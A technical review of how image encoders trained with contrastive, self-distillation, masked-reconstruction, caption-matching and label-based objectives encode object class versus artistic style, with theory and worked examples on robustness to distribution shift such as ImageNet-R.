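# How image encoders represent object class and artistic style, and what this means for robustness to distribution shift

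## Image encoders, object class, rendition style and the meanings of separability

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a fixed-length list of numbers, called an embedding. An embedding can be thought of as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Software for image search and recognition works on these points instead of on pixels. Images whose points lie close together count as similar, and a classifier assigns labels to regions of the space. Two network designs recur in the research. ResNet-50, a convolutional network, produces 2,048 numbers per image in the versions tested in *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders* (Lowe, Haurum and colleagues, 2024). ViT-B, a vision transformer, cuts the image into a grid of patches, processes them as a sequence and produces 768 numbers.

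A photograph of a clock and an embroidered clock belong to the same object class but differ in rendition style. An image's embedding can reflect its class, its style, both or neither. A classifier that has learned to recognise clocks from photographs applies the same rule to embroideries, so how well it recognises clocks in this unfamiliar style depends on where the encoder places their embeddings.

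Work on transfer between kinds of image often calls style "domain". In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) count object identity, shape and spatial layout as "content", and texture, colour palette and artistic rendering as "style". Their "content" is narrower than object class in one respect, because two photographs of different clocks share a class but not a layout.

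### Five pretraining objectives

Most encoders in this literature are trained with one of five kinds of loss. The first, cross-entropy, requires labelled images. A final layer turns the embedding into a probability for each class, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, object that such labels often reduce a rich image to a single concept from a fixed list.

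Contrastive learning needs no labels. The procedure makes two random variants of each image by cropping, recolouring and blurring, then pulls the embeddings of the two variants together and pushes those of other images away. SimCLR, the method of Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, takes the other images from the same training batch. MoCo-v3, from Chen, Xie and He (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, does so too, but compares the encoder's output with that of a second copy whose weights are a running average of the first copy's. The loss for one variant is

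−log [ exp(q·k⁺/τ) / ( exp(q·k⁺/τ) + Σ exp(q·k⁻/τ) ) ],

where q is the vector for that variant, k⁺ the vector for the other variant of the same image, each k⁻ a vector for some other image, and τ a constant that sets how sharply the loss distinguishes near from far.

DINO, a self-distillation method from Caron and colleagues, also compares variants of one image but does not contrast them with other images. A student network receives large and small crops of the image and learns to match a teacher network's output for the large crops. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. Centring and sharpening the teacher's output keeps the two networks from producing the same output for every image.

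Masked autoencoding (MAE) hides part of each image during training. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021), the encoder receives a random quarter of the image's patches, and a small network called the decoder fills in the pixels of the rest. After training, researchers discard the decoder and keep the encoder.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, which learns by matching images to their captions. It trains an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, using a contrastive loss. *Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models* (2024) writes this loss as two cross-entropy terms, one for finding the text that belongs to an image and one for finding the image that belongs to a text. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues introduced SigLIP in *Sigmoid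 Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023). SigLIP classifies each pair separately as matching or not, instead of comparing candidates with one another.

VICReg, which appears in some comparisons, is related to the contrastive methods. Like them, it trains the encoder to give variants of an image similar embeddings. It also penalises covariance between the embedding's dimensions so that they do not all carry the same information.

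These losses treat style differently. Chen and colleagues found that SimCLR needs strong colour distortion, because two crops of one picture usually share a colour distribution and a network can match them on that alone. Distorting the colours removes this shortcut, so the loss rewards encoding colour less. MAE works with little or no colour distortion and is trained to reconstruct pixels, whose values depend on texture and colour as well as on the object.

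### Distribution shift and ImageNet-R

A distribution shift is a difference between the images a model trained on and those it later has to handle. The relevant shift here is from photographs in training to drawings in testing. ImageNet, a labelled collection used in much of computer vision, is a clear example of photographic training data because its annotators were told to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence that humans recognise scenes from line drawings as quickly and accurately as from photographs.

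Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-R to measure how well classifiers recognise objects in renditions. The test set has 30,000 images covering 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They collected the images mainly from the photo-sharing site Flickr, by searching for a class name plus a word such as "cartoon", "origami", "embroidery" or "tattoo". Paid annotators kept the images that matched their class, and graduate students checked the selection. In choosing the 200 classes, the researchers favoured objects that are common in art, such as strawberries, over less common ones, such as radiators. They also avoided distinctions that are hard to show in a drawing, such as Norwich versus Norfolk terriers. A standard ResNet-50 misclassifies 7.9% of ordinary photographs of these classes and 63.9% of the renditions.

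The images have labels for both object class and artform. A classifier has to predict the object class, and Hendrycks and colleagues point out that artform is not part of the recognition task. Lowe and colleagues use both sets of labels, so the benchmark can show whether a group of embeddings reflects the objects or how they are depicted.

The labels are unbalanced: some classes have no images in some artforms, and the most common class has about eight times as many images as the rarest. An image's artform therefore gives some information about its class, and grouping images by artform alone would probably match the class labels slightly better than chance. The images in ImageNet-R also differ in more than style. The cartoon goldfish and the origami goldfish are different goldfish in different poses, and an origami goldfish has a different shape from a live one. Saha and colleagues vary the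 style while holding the scene fixed. Their test set shows each scene in 100 styles and each style on 100 scenes. This isolates style, but the images are less like those a deployed classifier would encounter.

### What "separable" can mean

Researchers describe encoders as separating, disentangling or entangling class and style. These terms refer to at least four different properties, and an embedding can have one without another.

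*Dominance* concerns the distances between image representations. If class dominates, a clock sketch lies nearer to clock photographs than to butterfly sketches; if style dominates, it lies nearer to the butterfly sketches. Clustering tests this directly because it groups nearby points without using labels. Lowe and colleagues compare the resulting groups with the class labels and with the style labels using adjusted mutual information (AMI), which is 0 for chance agreement and 100% for a perfect match. Clustering gives a fair idea of what a search for similar images would return, but it can easily miss information that contributes little to the distances.

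An attribute has *linear readability* if a linear probe can recover it from the embedding. A linear probe is a classifier that adds up the embedding's entries using weights learned from labelled examples, while the encoder stays fixed. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) explain that the probe is restricted to linear rules because a sufficiently powerful readout could memorise the answers for any encoder that gives different images different embeddings, so its success would not be evidence about the encoder. For a ViT-Large network trained with MAE's default settings, however, He and colleagues report 73.5% accuracy on ImageNet from a linear probe and 84.9% after fine-tuning, which means further training of the encoder's own weights. A weak probe result can therefore mean that the information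 is present in a form no weighted sum can recover, or that the encoder is a good starting point for learning it.

Uselis and colleagues note that CLIP's text encoder supplies the weights for a probe. An image's score for "cat" is the dot product of its embedding with the text encoder's vector for "a photo of a cat". This method, called zero-shot classification, needs no labelled training images.

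*Orthogonality* concerns the angle between two directions. The weights of a class probe define a direction in which the score for, say, "clock" rises, and the weights of a style probe define another. If the two directions meet at a right angle, their cosine is 0, and moving along the style direction doesn't change the class score. Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022) compare probe weights in this way in *Connect, Not Collapse*, while Uselis and colleagues use the difference between embeddings of images that differ in one attribute. The two methods can give different angles. Small cosines also need careful interpretation, because near-orthogonality is partly due to the high number of dimensions. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.04.

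*Removability* means that class survives when the part of the embedding that carries style is deleted, and vice versa. *TRACE* (2026), a method for transferring artistic style between images, relies on this property. It models each CLIP embedding as an overall mean plus a content effect, a style effect and a residual, then subtracts the content part from the embedding of the image that supplies the style.

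Saha and colleagues use a graded test of removability. They learn a change of coordinates that splits the embedding into a content block, a style block and a remainder. The change may only reorder the neurons, may rotate the whole space, or may be a more general invertible linear map that allows oblique axes. If reordering is enough, separate neurons carry content and style. If only the general map works, content and style have their own directions, but these are not at right angles. For image encoders, they check the split by searching within one block at a time. A search in the content block should return the same scene in other styles, and a search in the style block should return other scenes in the same style.

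Much apparent disagreement comes from confusing these properties. Saha and colleagues conclude that content and style occupy separable linear subspaces in vision models. *Chameleon* (2026), a method for inserting objects into pictures of another style, describes style and content as entangled in DINOv3, a later member of the DINO family. Its evidence is that when the method used raw DINOv3 embeddings as a style signal, people from the background appeared where the inserted object should have been. Both statements can be true, because a learned linear map may still separate content from style when the whole vector carries both.

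Invariance differs from all four properties. An encoder is invariant to style if changing the style of an image does not change its embedding, so a photograph and a sketch of the same clock have the same embedding. Distances between embeddings then reflect class rather than style, a probe cannot predict style better than chance, and there is no style direction to measure or remove. Probing for both attributes, measuring the angle between their directions and removing only one of them make sense only if the embedding encodes style.

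Conventional methods for adapting a classifier to a new domain still aim for invariance, though usually a looser kind that applies to groups of embeddings rather than individual ones. The reasoning, as Shen and colleagues describe it, is that if the embeddings of photographs and sketches are indistinguishable as groups, a classifier that does well on photographs should also do well on sketches. A small example shows why invariance is more than a classifier needs and how the group-level version can fail.

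### An example in two dimensions

Suppose an encoder produces two-dimensional embeddings and places a clock photo at (1, 3), a butterfly photo at (−1, 3), a clock sketch at (1, −3) and a butterfly sketch at (−1, −3). This example follows one by Shen and colleagues, who train on sketches and test on photographs, but here the classifier trains on the photographs.

The two images in each style lie 2 apart, while the two images of each class lie 6 apart. An algorithm that looks for two clusters will therefore put the photos in one and the sketches in the other. These clusters match style exactly but give no information about class, so by the standard of dominance this encoder looks useless for telling clocks from butterflies.

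Many lines could serve as a class boundary fitted to the two photos alone, but the one with the widest margin is the vertical axis, which assigns "clock" wherever the first coordinate is positive. This rule also classifies both sketches correctly. The other properties hold too. A linear probe can read class from the first coordinate and style from the second, the two directions are at right angles, and setting the second coordinate to zero erases style without changing class. Dominance, unlike these properties, depends on scale. Dividing every second coordinate by ten leaves the two clocks only 0.6 apart, so the clusters now follow class, but the photo-trained boundary does not move.

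The position of the sketches decides the outcome. The table keeps the photos fixed and moves only the sketches.

| Arrangement | Clock sketch | Butterfly sketch | Sketches the photo-trained boundary gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, −3) | (−1, −3) | 2 of 2 |
| Swapped | (−1, −3) | (1, −3) | 0 of 2 |
| Shifted sideways | (4, −3) | (2, −3) | 1 of 2 |
| Invariant | (1, 3) | (−1, 3) | 2 of 2 |

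With the sketches swapped, class remains perfectly separable within each style. The clusters are unchanged, and the class direction in each style is still at right angles to the style direction. The same vertical line separates the classes in both styles, but the classes are on opposite sides for sketches, so a boundary trained on photos misclassifies every sketch. A linear probe trained on all four images also fails, because no straight line puts both clocks on one side and both butterflies on the other. It can classify at most three of the four correctly.

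Deleting style makes the swapped arrangement worse. Once the second coordinate is zero, the clock photo and the butterfly sketch occupy the same point, so no classifier can tell them apart. The photos as a group now occupy the same two points as the sketches, which satisfies collective invariance, but the classifier still gets every sketch wrong. Training that forces two domains to look alike can pair up their images arbitrarily, a known weakness that Shen and colleagues mention. In their theory, whether contrastive training produces the original or the swapped arrangement depends on how readily random cropping and recolouring turn one kind of image into another.

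The sideways shift causes a milder failure. The step from butterfly to clock is the same in both styles, 2 units to the right, but sketching an object also moves it 3 units to the right, which carries the butterfly across the boundary. A tilted line still separates the classes perfectly, so a probe trained on all four images classifies them all correctly. High probe accuracy on a mixture of styles therefore does not guarantee that a boundary learned in one style will work in another.

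A formula brings out what the successful arrangements have in common. Write the embedding of an image as

z(class, style) = m + a(class) + b(style),

with one fixed vector m, one vector for each class and one for each style. In the original arrangement m is zero, a is (1, 0) for clocks and (−1, 0) for butterflies, and b is (0, 3) for photos and (0, −3) for sketches. The shifted and invariant arrangements fit the formula too. The swapped one does not, because there the effect of being a clock depends on the style. Where the formula holds, the step from one class to another is the same vector in every style, and the photo-trained boundary can fail only if a change of style moves images far enough along that vector. In this example any sideways movement of less than 1 unit is harmless.

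So robustness to a change of style requires that the styles share a class direction and that changing the style moves images little along it. Invariance meets this requirement by making b the same for all styles, but that isn't necessary. In the original arrangement, style moves an image three times as far as class does, and the classifier loses no accuracy. AMI, the accuracy of a probe trained and tested within one style, and the angle between class and style within one style are common measurements, but they can't show whether the direction is shared. All three are the same for the original arrangement, where transfer is perfect, and the swapped one, where it fails completely. To tell the two arrangements apart, one has to fit the class boundary in one style and apply it in another, or fit it in each style separately and compare the two directions.

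## Theory: what each training objective should keep

A class boundary learned from photographs works on sketches only if the two styles share a class direction. None of the five pretraining losses contains a term for this, but a shared direction may still appear, depending on which images the loss treats as alike. Several groups have tried to derive mathematically whether it does. Most of their results concern contrastive learning, which treats two variants of the same image as alike. Augmentation produces these variants by randomly cropping, recolouring and blurring the original.

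### Content and style as augmentation defines them

*Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) models each image x as a function of hidden variables z, such as an object's shape, position and colour, so that x = f(z). The variables are divided into two blocks, z = (c, s). Content, c, consists of the variables that augmentation never changes, and style, s, consists of those it sometimes changes.

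Their main theorem concerns an encoder g that outputs one number between 0 and 1 for each content variable and minimises

E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x)),

where x̃ is a variant of x and H is entropy, a measure of how widely the embeddings spread out. Such an encoder recovers the content block up to an invertible map. Anyone who knew the embedding could in principle work out c, and anyone who knew c could work out the embedding.

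In the proof, the first term is minimised only if the embedding stays the same when style changes. Every style variable changes some of the time, so the embedding cannot depend on any of them. The entropy term then favours an embedding that uses all of the content. A contrastive loss approaches this two-term objective as the number of comparison images grows, because pulling variants together corresponds to the first term and pushing other images apart to the second.

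The theorem does not assume that content and style are independent, so it allows for hares that tend to match the colour of their surroundings. Its other assumptions are stronger:

- The function f is smooth and invertible, so no two settings of the hidden variables produce the same image.
- All hidden variables are continuous, which object class is not.
- Every style variable has some chance of changing, and can move to any value near its current one.
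- The encoder has exactly as many outputs as there are content variables, and training finds the global minimum with unlimited data.

The invertible map can also be arbitrarily nonlinear. The theorem therefore establishes what information the embedding contains, but it does not guarantee that a linear probe can recover that information or that there is a shared class direction.

In a simulation with five content and five style variables, von Kügelgen and colleagues could predict content almost perfectly from the learned embedding (R² of 0.98 or more, where 1 is perfect). The R² for style was 0.07 when style was independent of content and always changed between variants. It rose to 0.80 when style depended on content and each style variable changed three times out of four. Much of that rise is consistent with the theorem, because content alone then helps predict style. A probe may likewise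 predict style from an embedding because style is correlated with class.

Their test with images uses Causal3DIdent, a set of computer renderings of seven objects, including a teapot, a hare and a dragon. Each image is labelled with the object's true position, rotation and hue, the background hue, and the position and hue of a spotlight. They trained a small convolutional network contrastively under different augmentations and tested what could be predicted from its embedding. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the score for object class was 0.42 with colour distortion alone and 0.28 with large crops alone. Combining small crops with colour distortion raised it to 1.00. With cropping alone, the background hue remained perfectly predictable, which is consistent with the colour shortcut seen with SimCLR.

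These results only partly support the theorem. Class never changes between variants, so it should have survived every augmentation. It survived whenever the researchers re-rendered the scene with altered hidden variables, but not always when they edited the image. They suggest that image edits introduce variation that the theoretical model doesn't cover, and that the network learned shortcuts. They also conclude that cropping plus colour distortion isolates class as the only content, but their results don't support this. With small crops and colour distortion, the spotlight's position was still predictable with an R² of 0.93, even though it had been drawn independently of class.

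In the theorem, "style" means whatever the augmentations alter, and von Kügelgen and colleagues stress that the choice of augmentations determines the split between content and style. This definition matters most for drawings and paintings. Colour distortion alters a picture's palette and blurring removes some fine texture, but no standard augmentation turns fur into stitches or a clock into folded paper. To the extent that cropping, recolouring and blurring leave a rendition style intact, it belongs to the theorem's content block, and an ideal contrastive encoder would keep it.

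### Four images and the links between them

Shen and colleagues allow for augmentation occasionally changing an image's class or rendition style, and calculate the resulting embeddings. Their crops can keep as little as 8% of an image, and a patch of fur may not be enough to identify the animal. Removing colour can make a photograph look more like a sketch. Shen and colleagues model augmentation as a graph in which each image is a node and the weight of the link between two images is the probability of drawing them as a pair of variants of one original.

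The smallest version has four nodes and four link weights. The weight is ρ for the same class and style, α for the same class in different styles, β for different classes in the same style, and γ when both differ. Together they form a matrix A:

| | Clock sketch | Butterfly sketch | Clock photo | Butterfly photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock sketch | ρ | β | α | γ |
| Butterfly sketch | β | ρ | γ | α |
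| Clock photo | α | γ | ρ | β |
| Butterfly photo | γ | α | β | ρ |

For the loss they use a contrastive variant that is easier to analyse than SimCLR's:

−2 E[φ(x)·φ(x⁺)] + E[(φ(x)·φ(x′))²].

Here φ is the encoder, x and x⁺ are variants of one image, and x′ comes from a random image. The first term rewards large dot products between linked images, and the second penalizes large dot products in general. Completing the square shows that the loss is, up to a constant, the squared difference between the table of dot products and a multiple of A. An encoder with k outputs therefore minimizes the loss by giving the best k-dimensional approximation to A. By a standard result in linear algebra, the solution consists of the k eigenvectors of A with the largest eigenvalues, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue.

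An eigenvector of A is a list of numbers that A only rescales. One is (1, −1, 1, −1), which is positive for clocks and negative for butterflies. Multiplying the first row of A by this vector gives ρ − β + α − γ. The second row gives the same quantity with the opposite sign, and the last two rows repeat the first two, so the eigenvalue is ρ + α − β − γ. The other three eigenvectors follow in the same way. The last two columns of the table give the eigenvalues for two sets of weights, both with ρ = 10 and β = 4.

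| Axis | Pattern over the four images | Eigenvalue | α = 3, γ = 1 | α = 1, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | (1, 1, 1, 1) | ρ + α + β + γ | 18 | 18 |
| Style | (1, 1, −1, −1) | ρ + β − α − γ | 10 | 10 |
| Class | (1, −1, 1, −1) | ρ + α − β − γ | 8 | 4 |
| Mixed | (1, −1, −1, 1) | ρ + γ − α − β | 4 | 8 |

Suppose the encoder has three outputs. With the first set of weights, it keeps the constant, style and class axes. The constant is the same for every image and can be ignored. The style coordinate is √10 ≈ 3.16 for the sketches and −3.16 for the photos, and the class coordinate is √8 ≈ 2.83 for the clocks and −2.83 for the butterflies. A maximum-margin classifier trained on the two sketches uses only the class coordinate, so it classifies both photos correctly.

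With the second set, a clock photo has stronger links to butterfly sketches than to clock sketches. The mixed axis now has the eigenvalue 8 and replaces the class axis. The sketches stay where they were, but the clock and butterfly photos trade places, as in the swapped arrangement of the two-dimensional example. The classifier trained on sketches therefore gets both photos wrong.

The class eigenvalue exceeds the mixed one by 2(α − γ), so the class axis ranks above the mixed one exactly when α is greater than γ. The style eigenvalue exceeds the class one by 2(β − α), so the style axis is longer than the class axis exactly when β is greater than α. The first set of weights meets both conditions, so clusters would follow style while the class boundary transfers perfectly, as in the original two-dimensional arrangement. With these weights, an encoder with only two outputs would keep the constant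 and style axes and lose class altogether.

Shen and colleagues' Theorem 1 extends the argument to r classes, two styles and n images of each class in each style. Links now appear at random, with the probabilities ρ, α, β and γ. The theorem requires ρ to exceed α and β, and both of these to exceed γ. For large enough n, a linear classifier trained on one style then has an error on the other of at most the order of

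poly(r) / [η⁴ (min(α, β) − γ)² n]

with probability at least 0.999. Here poly(r) is a polynomial in the number of classes and η is the strength of a penalty on large classifier weights. A companion result shows that another linear classifier can predict the style of an image from the same embedding, with an error that also shrinks as n grows.

The theorem fixes the embedding at r + 1 dimensions, which is just enough for one constant axis, r − 1 class axes and one style axis, and leaves no room for axes that mix class and style. Real encoders have far more dimensions. The theorem also assumes the same link weights for every pair of classes, and Shen and colleagues describe the set-up as highly stylised.

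### Do real images satisfy the condition?

The main test uses 40 classes from DomainNet in four styles: photographs, sketches, paintings and clipart. Choosing one style for training and another for testing gives 12 ordered pairs. For each pair, Shen and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-50 on unlabelled images in both styles, then fine-tuned it on labelled images in the training style. They used SwAV, a method related to contrastive learning that compares the cluster assignments of two variants of an image instead of their embeddings.

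The link weights were estimated by training classifiers to tell apart augmented images from two groups, each with a single class and style. The error rate served as a measure of how strongly augmentation connects the groups. The average error was 27.4% when only style differed (α), 32.9% when only class differed (β) and 25.1% when both differed (γ). As required, α and β both exceed γ, though α does so only slightly. For photographs and sketches, α is 21.5% and γ is 20.5%.

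Whether style should dominate the distances depends on how α and β are estimated. In the figures above, β exceeds α, so the style axis should be the longer one. When Shen and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP instead of training classifiers from scratch, the errors fell to 4.6% for α, 1.4% for β and 0.5% for γ, which reverses the order of α and β. They suggest that CLIP's captions may have made its embeddings more informative about class than about style. Because α exceeds γ under both methods, the prediction that the class boundary transfers holds under both, but the prediction about clustering holds only under the first.

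The ratios α/γ and β/γ account for much of the variation in SwAV's accuracy across the 12 pairs (R² = 0.78). R² is 0.79 for MoCo-v2 and 0.60 for MoCo-v3, but averages only 0.21 for methods that do not use contrastive pretraining. The fit puts most of the weight on α/γ, as the four-image example would suggest. With two fitted parameters and 12 data points, this evidence is more suggestive than conclusive.

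An ablation on Living-17 gives more direct evidence. Living-17 is a set of animal classes whose two domains contain different subtypes, such as gibbons in one and gorillas in the other. The researchers pretrained only on images that a domain classifier could easily assign to one domain, leaving out those that bridge the two. Accuracy on the target domain was 4 to 16 percentage points lower than after pretraining on random subsets of the same size.

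The theory applies only when pretraining includes images from both domains, because images left out of pretraining are not in the graph. On Living-17, SwAV reached 75.1% on the target domain after pretraining on both domains but only 62.7% after pretraining on the source alone, slightly below the 63.3% from ordinary supervised training with equally strong augmentation. Testing an encoder on ImageNet-R after pretraining it only on photographs resembles the source-only case. The theorem does not guarantee good performance there, though links among photographs might still produce useful features.

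### Comparison with training for invariance

Domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN) pursue invariance directly. An encoder feeds two classifiers, one for object class and one for domain. The encoder learns to minimise

class loss on labelled source images − λ × domain loss on all images,

while the domain classifier tries to keep its own loss low. The encoder therefore improves by making class easy to predict and domain hard to predict, with λ setting the balance.

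Shen and colleagues compared this method with contrastive pretraining on four tasks, using strong augmentation throughout. The table gives target-domain accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Supervised training on source only | DANN | Contrastive pretraining, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet, mean of 12 pairs | 37.7 | 45.8 | 44.9 |
| Living-17 | 63.3 | 71.3 | 75.1 |
| Entity-30 | 52.5 | 57.5 | 62.0 |
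| STL-10 to CIFAR-10 | 57.4 | 55.2 | 75.4 |

Only DomainNet involves a change of rendition style, and there the two methods have nearly the same accuracy despite their different embeddings. With SwAV's embeddings, a linear classifier confuses two styles of the same class 7.5% of the time, about as often as it confuses two classes in the same style (7.0%). With DANN's embeddings, the error is 13.6% for styles and 5.7% for classes. DANN makes styles harder to tell apart, though the classifier still usually distinguishes them, and gains less than one point of accuracy on average.

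The results differ greatly by direction of transfer, which the average doesn't show. When the test images are photographs, SwAV averages 59.9% across the individual pairs and DANN 46.2%. When the models train on photographs and are tested on the other three styles, DANN leads by 54.7% to 50.5%. This direction is harder and more relevant to ImageNet-R. DANN's advantage is largest for sketches (54.2% to 43.8%), while SwAV does better on paintings (54.6% to 51.3%). Contrastive pretraining can therefore match invariance training without removing style, but not for every pair of styles.

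A constructed example with two labelled source images and six unlabelled target images shows how training for invariance can lead to errors. Augmentation can turn the source images into four of the target images but cannot reach the other two in one step. A supervised classifier can reach its minimum loss and still misclassify those two, for a target error of one third. DANN can make the same mistake by pairing the images of the two domains arbitrarily. Contrastive pretraining uses the links from one target image to the next to classify all six correctly, provided that α exceeds β + γ. The example does not show that supervised training and DANN usually fail this way.

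### Which angles are informative

If contrastive encoders put class and style on separate axes, the weights of a class probe and a style probe should be nearly at right angles. Shen and colleagues measured this in SwAV's embeddings before fine-tuning and found an average cosine between class and domain directions of 0.013 to 0.016 on Living-17 and 0.018 on DomainNet.

Two random directions would produce about the same figure. In d dimensions, their mean absolute cosine is approximately √(2/(πd)), which is 0.018 for the 2,048 outputs of a standard ResNet-50. The averages for individual DomainNet pairs are all positive and lie between 0.015 and 0.024, which suggests that they are averages of absolute values and can be compared with this baseline. The measurement rules out a strong overlap between class and style, but it is not evidence that training made them orthogonal.

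The angle between class directions fitted in different styles is more informative. Its cosine would be −1 in the swapped arrangement, but Shen and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.40 on Living-17 and 0.19 on DomainNet, roughly 22 and 10 times the chance level. The two styles therefore share part of a class direction.

These cosines correspond to angles of about 67 and 79 degrees, so the agreement is far from complete. Some of the difference may be noise, because probes trained on different images would have different weights even if the true direction were the same. The cosine between probes trained on separate halves of one style would help estimate how much. Fine-tuning on labelled images in one style raised the DomainNet figure from 0.19 to 0.26 and left the class and style directions as close to perpendicular as before.

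### A weaker condition for transfer

Theorem 1 requires β to exceed γ as well, although β plays no part in whether the class axis outranks the mixed one. HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Separability*, remove this requirement. Their argument is easiest to see when the encoder has enough dimensions to reproduce every link weight as a dot product. Take the difference between the embeddings of the clock sketch and the butterfly sketch as the class direction. The score of the clock photo along it is then

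φ(clock photo)·φ(clock sketch) − φ(clock photo)·φ(butterfly sketch) = α − γ.

In the worked example the score is 2 with the first set of weights and −2 with the second. Neither ρ nor β appears.

The same embedding can support two kinds of transfer. A dog-versus-cat classifier trained on photographs can work on sketches, and a photo-versus-sketch classifier trained on dogs can work on cats. An earlier type of theory required links between images of the same class in different styles to be stronger than links between images of different classes in the same style. That condition can explain either kind of transfer, but not both. HaoChen and colleagues require only that links between images sharing a class or a style be stronger than links between images sharing neither.

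Real embeddings have far fewer dimensions than there are images, so their dot products approximate the link weights poorly. To correct for this, HaoChen and colleagues average the embeddings of each source class and multiply the result by the covariance matrix of all embeddings, which gives more weight to directions in which the embeddings vary widely. This resembles taking extra steps in a random walk on the graph. A walk that starts at a clock photo is more likely to reach clock sketches than butterfly sketches, but after too many steps its position barely depends on where it started.

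On Living-17, an ordinary linear probe fitted to the source domain reached 54.7% on the target. Classifying by class averages reached 67.4%, and the covariance correction raised this to 72.0%. On Entity-30, a broader set of ImageNet classes split in the same way, the figures were 46.4%, 62.3% and 65.1%. Plain averaging did worse than the probe on the source domain. Because the encoder was the same in each comparison, a probe's poor result under distribution shift can reflect the choice of boundary as much as the embedding.

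The guarantee still requires same-class links to exceed different-class links by a constant factor, and a factor of 8 is sufficient. In Shen and colleagues' DomainNet estimates, the ratio of α to γ is only 1.1 when they train classifiers from scratch and 8.5 when they start from CLIP. These estimates use error rates as a rough stand-in for link weights, so we can't tell from either number whether DomainNet meets the condition.

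### Why one theory discards style and the other keeps it

The two contrastive theories lead to opposite conclusions about "style" because the word means something different in each. Von Kügelgen and colleagues use it to mean whatever augmentation changes, while Shen and colleagues use it for a label such as "sketch", which augmentation seldom changes.

The four-image graph can represent both cases. Suppose an augmentation could turn photographs into sketches and back so freely that a variant's style was independent of the original's. A clock photo would then be linked equally strongly to clock photos and clock sketches, so α would equal ρ, and γ would equal β for the same reason. Averaging ρ with α and β with γ in the first set of weights gives ρ = α = 6.5 and β = γ = 2.5. The class eigenvalue is still 8, but the style and mixed eigenvalues are both 0, so style disappears from the embedding,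 as the theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues requires. With ordinary crops and colour changes, the style eigenvalue stays well above zero and the encoder keeps the style axis.

How much style an encoder keeps also depends on its number of output dimensions. The theorem in which the encoder discards style assumes exactly enough dimensions for the content. When von Kügelgen and colleagues gave the encoder more, it used the extra dimensions to encode some style, because that increased the entropy. Encoders with 768 or 2,048 outputs probably have more dimensions than the content needs. For sketches, paintings and embroidery, both theories therefore suggest that contrastive encoders trained with ordinary augmentations should retain a good deal of rendition style.

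This reasoning may not extend to DINO, because its loss has no explicit entropy term. Von Kügelgen and colleagues leave open whether methods of this kind have an equivalent guarantee. Applied to CLIP by analogy, the reasoning suggests that embeddings should keep what captions mention, usually the object and sometimes the medium, as in "a watercolour of a clock".

### Cross-entropy

Training on labels can give images similar embeddings even when no augmentation connects them. Papyan, Han and Donoho described the extreme case in 2020 and called it neural collapse. When training continues after a network classifies all its training images correctly, the embeddings of each class contract towards a single point, and these points become equally distant from one another. This contraction also shrinks any style differences within a class.

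Neural collapse describes how a network represents its training images. If these are all photographs, it constrains where the network places photographs of clocks, but not where it places sketches. Two networks could collapse identically on photographs while one places sketches near the correct classes and the other swaps sketches between classes.

*Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) studies a linear model that predicts labels by minimising squared error, on inputs that contain both useful features and irrelevant noise. As the number of labelled examples grows, the model converges to the one it would have learned without the noise, whatever the augmentation. It learns to ignore the noise because examples with the same label contain different values of it. A network could learn to ignore style in the same way from photographs, cartoons and sketches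 all labelled "clock", but ImageNet contains few cartoons or sketches because of its photographs-only rule.

### Reconstruction and prediction in latent space

An ordinary autoencoder compresses an image and reconstructs it. In the linear case this amounts to keeping the directions with the most variance, useful or not. Medina Moreira, Bardone and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Hidden Advantage of Mask Resampling*, show that masking changes what the loss rewards. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the pixels and r is the direction the encoder keeps, the two rewards are proportional to

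rᵀΣr without masking, and rᵀ(Σ − diag Σ)r with masking.

Subtracting the diagonal removes each pixel's own variance, because a hidden pixel cannot help to predict itself. Only correlations between pixels remain.

In an example with three pixels, the first two have variance 1 and covariance 0.5, and the third is independent noise with variance 4. Without masking, the reward is 4 for encoding the noisy pixel and 1.5 for encoding the average direction of the first two. With masking, these rewards become 0 and 0.5. In a high-dimensional version of this model, Medina Moreira and colleagues prove that a masked linear autoencoder finds the shared feature once the number of samples is a large enough multiple of the number of pixels. When the noise is suitably uneven, the unmasked version fails no matter how large that multiple is.

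Their model contains no artistic styles, but it applies to them fairly directly. Rendition style is a shared feature, since visible stitches in one corner of an image help to predict stitches in another, and a limited palette helps to predict the colours of hidden patches. Masked reconstruction should therefore keep style and discard noise confined to single pixels. It should also keep the object, because half a clock face helps to predict the other half. Kong, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Masked Autoencoders via Hierarchical Latent Variable Models*, find that the masking ratio and patch size determine how abstract the recovered variables are, and that extreme ratios lead to low-level ones.

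Van Assel and colleagues compare reconstruction with joint embedding, their term for methods such as SimCLR and DINO that bring the embeddings of variants together. Their linear model has an exact solution, and its simplest case has one useful feature with variance v and one irrelevant feature with variance w. Augmentation adds variance θ to the useful feature and aw to the irrelevant one, so a measures how strongly augmentation disturbs what the encoder should ignore. If there is room for only one feature, each method keeps the one with the higher score:

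| Method | Score of the useful feature | Score of the irrelevant feature |
|---|---|---|
| Joint embedding | v / (v + θ) | 1 / (1 + a) |
| Reconstruction | v² / (v + θ) | w / (1 + a) |

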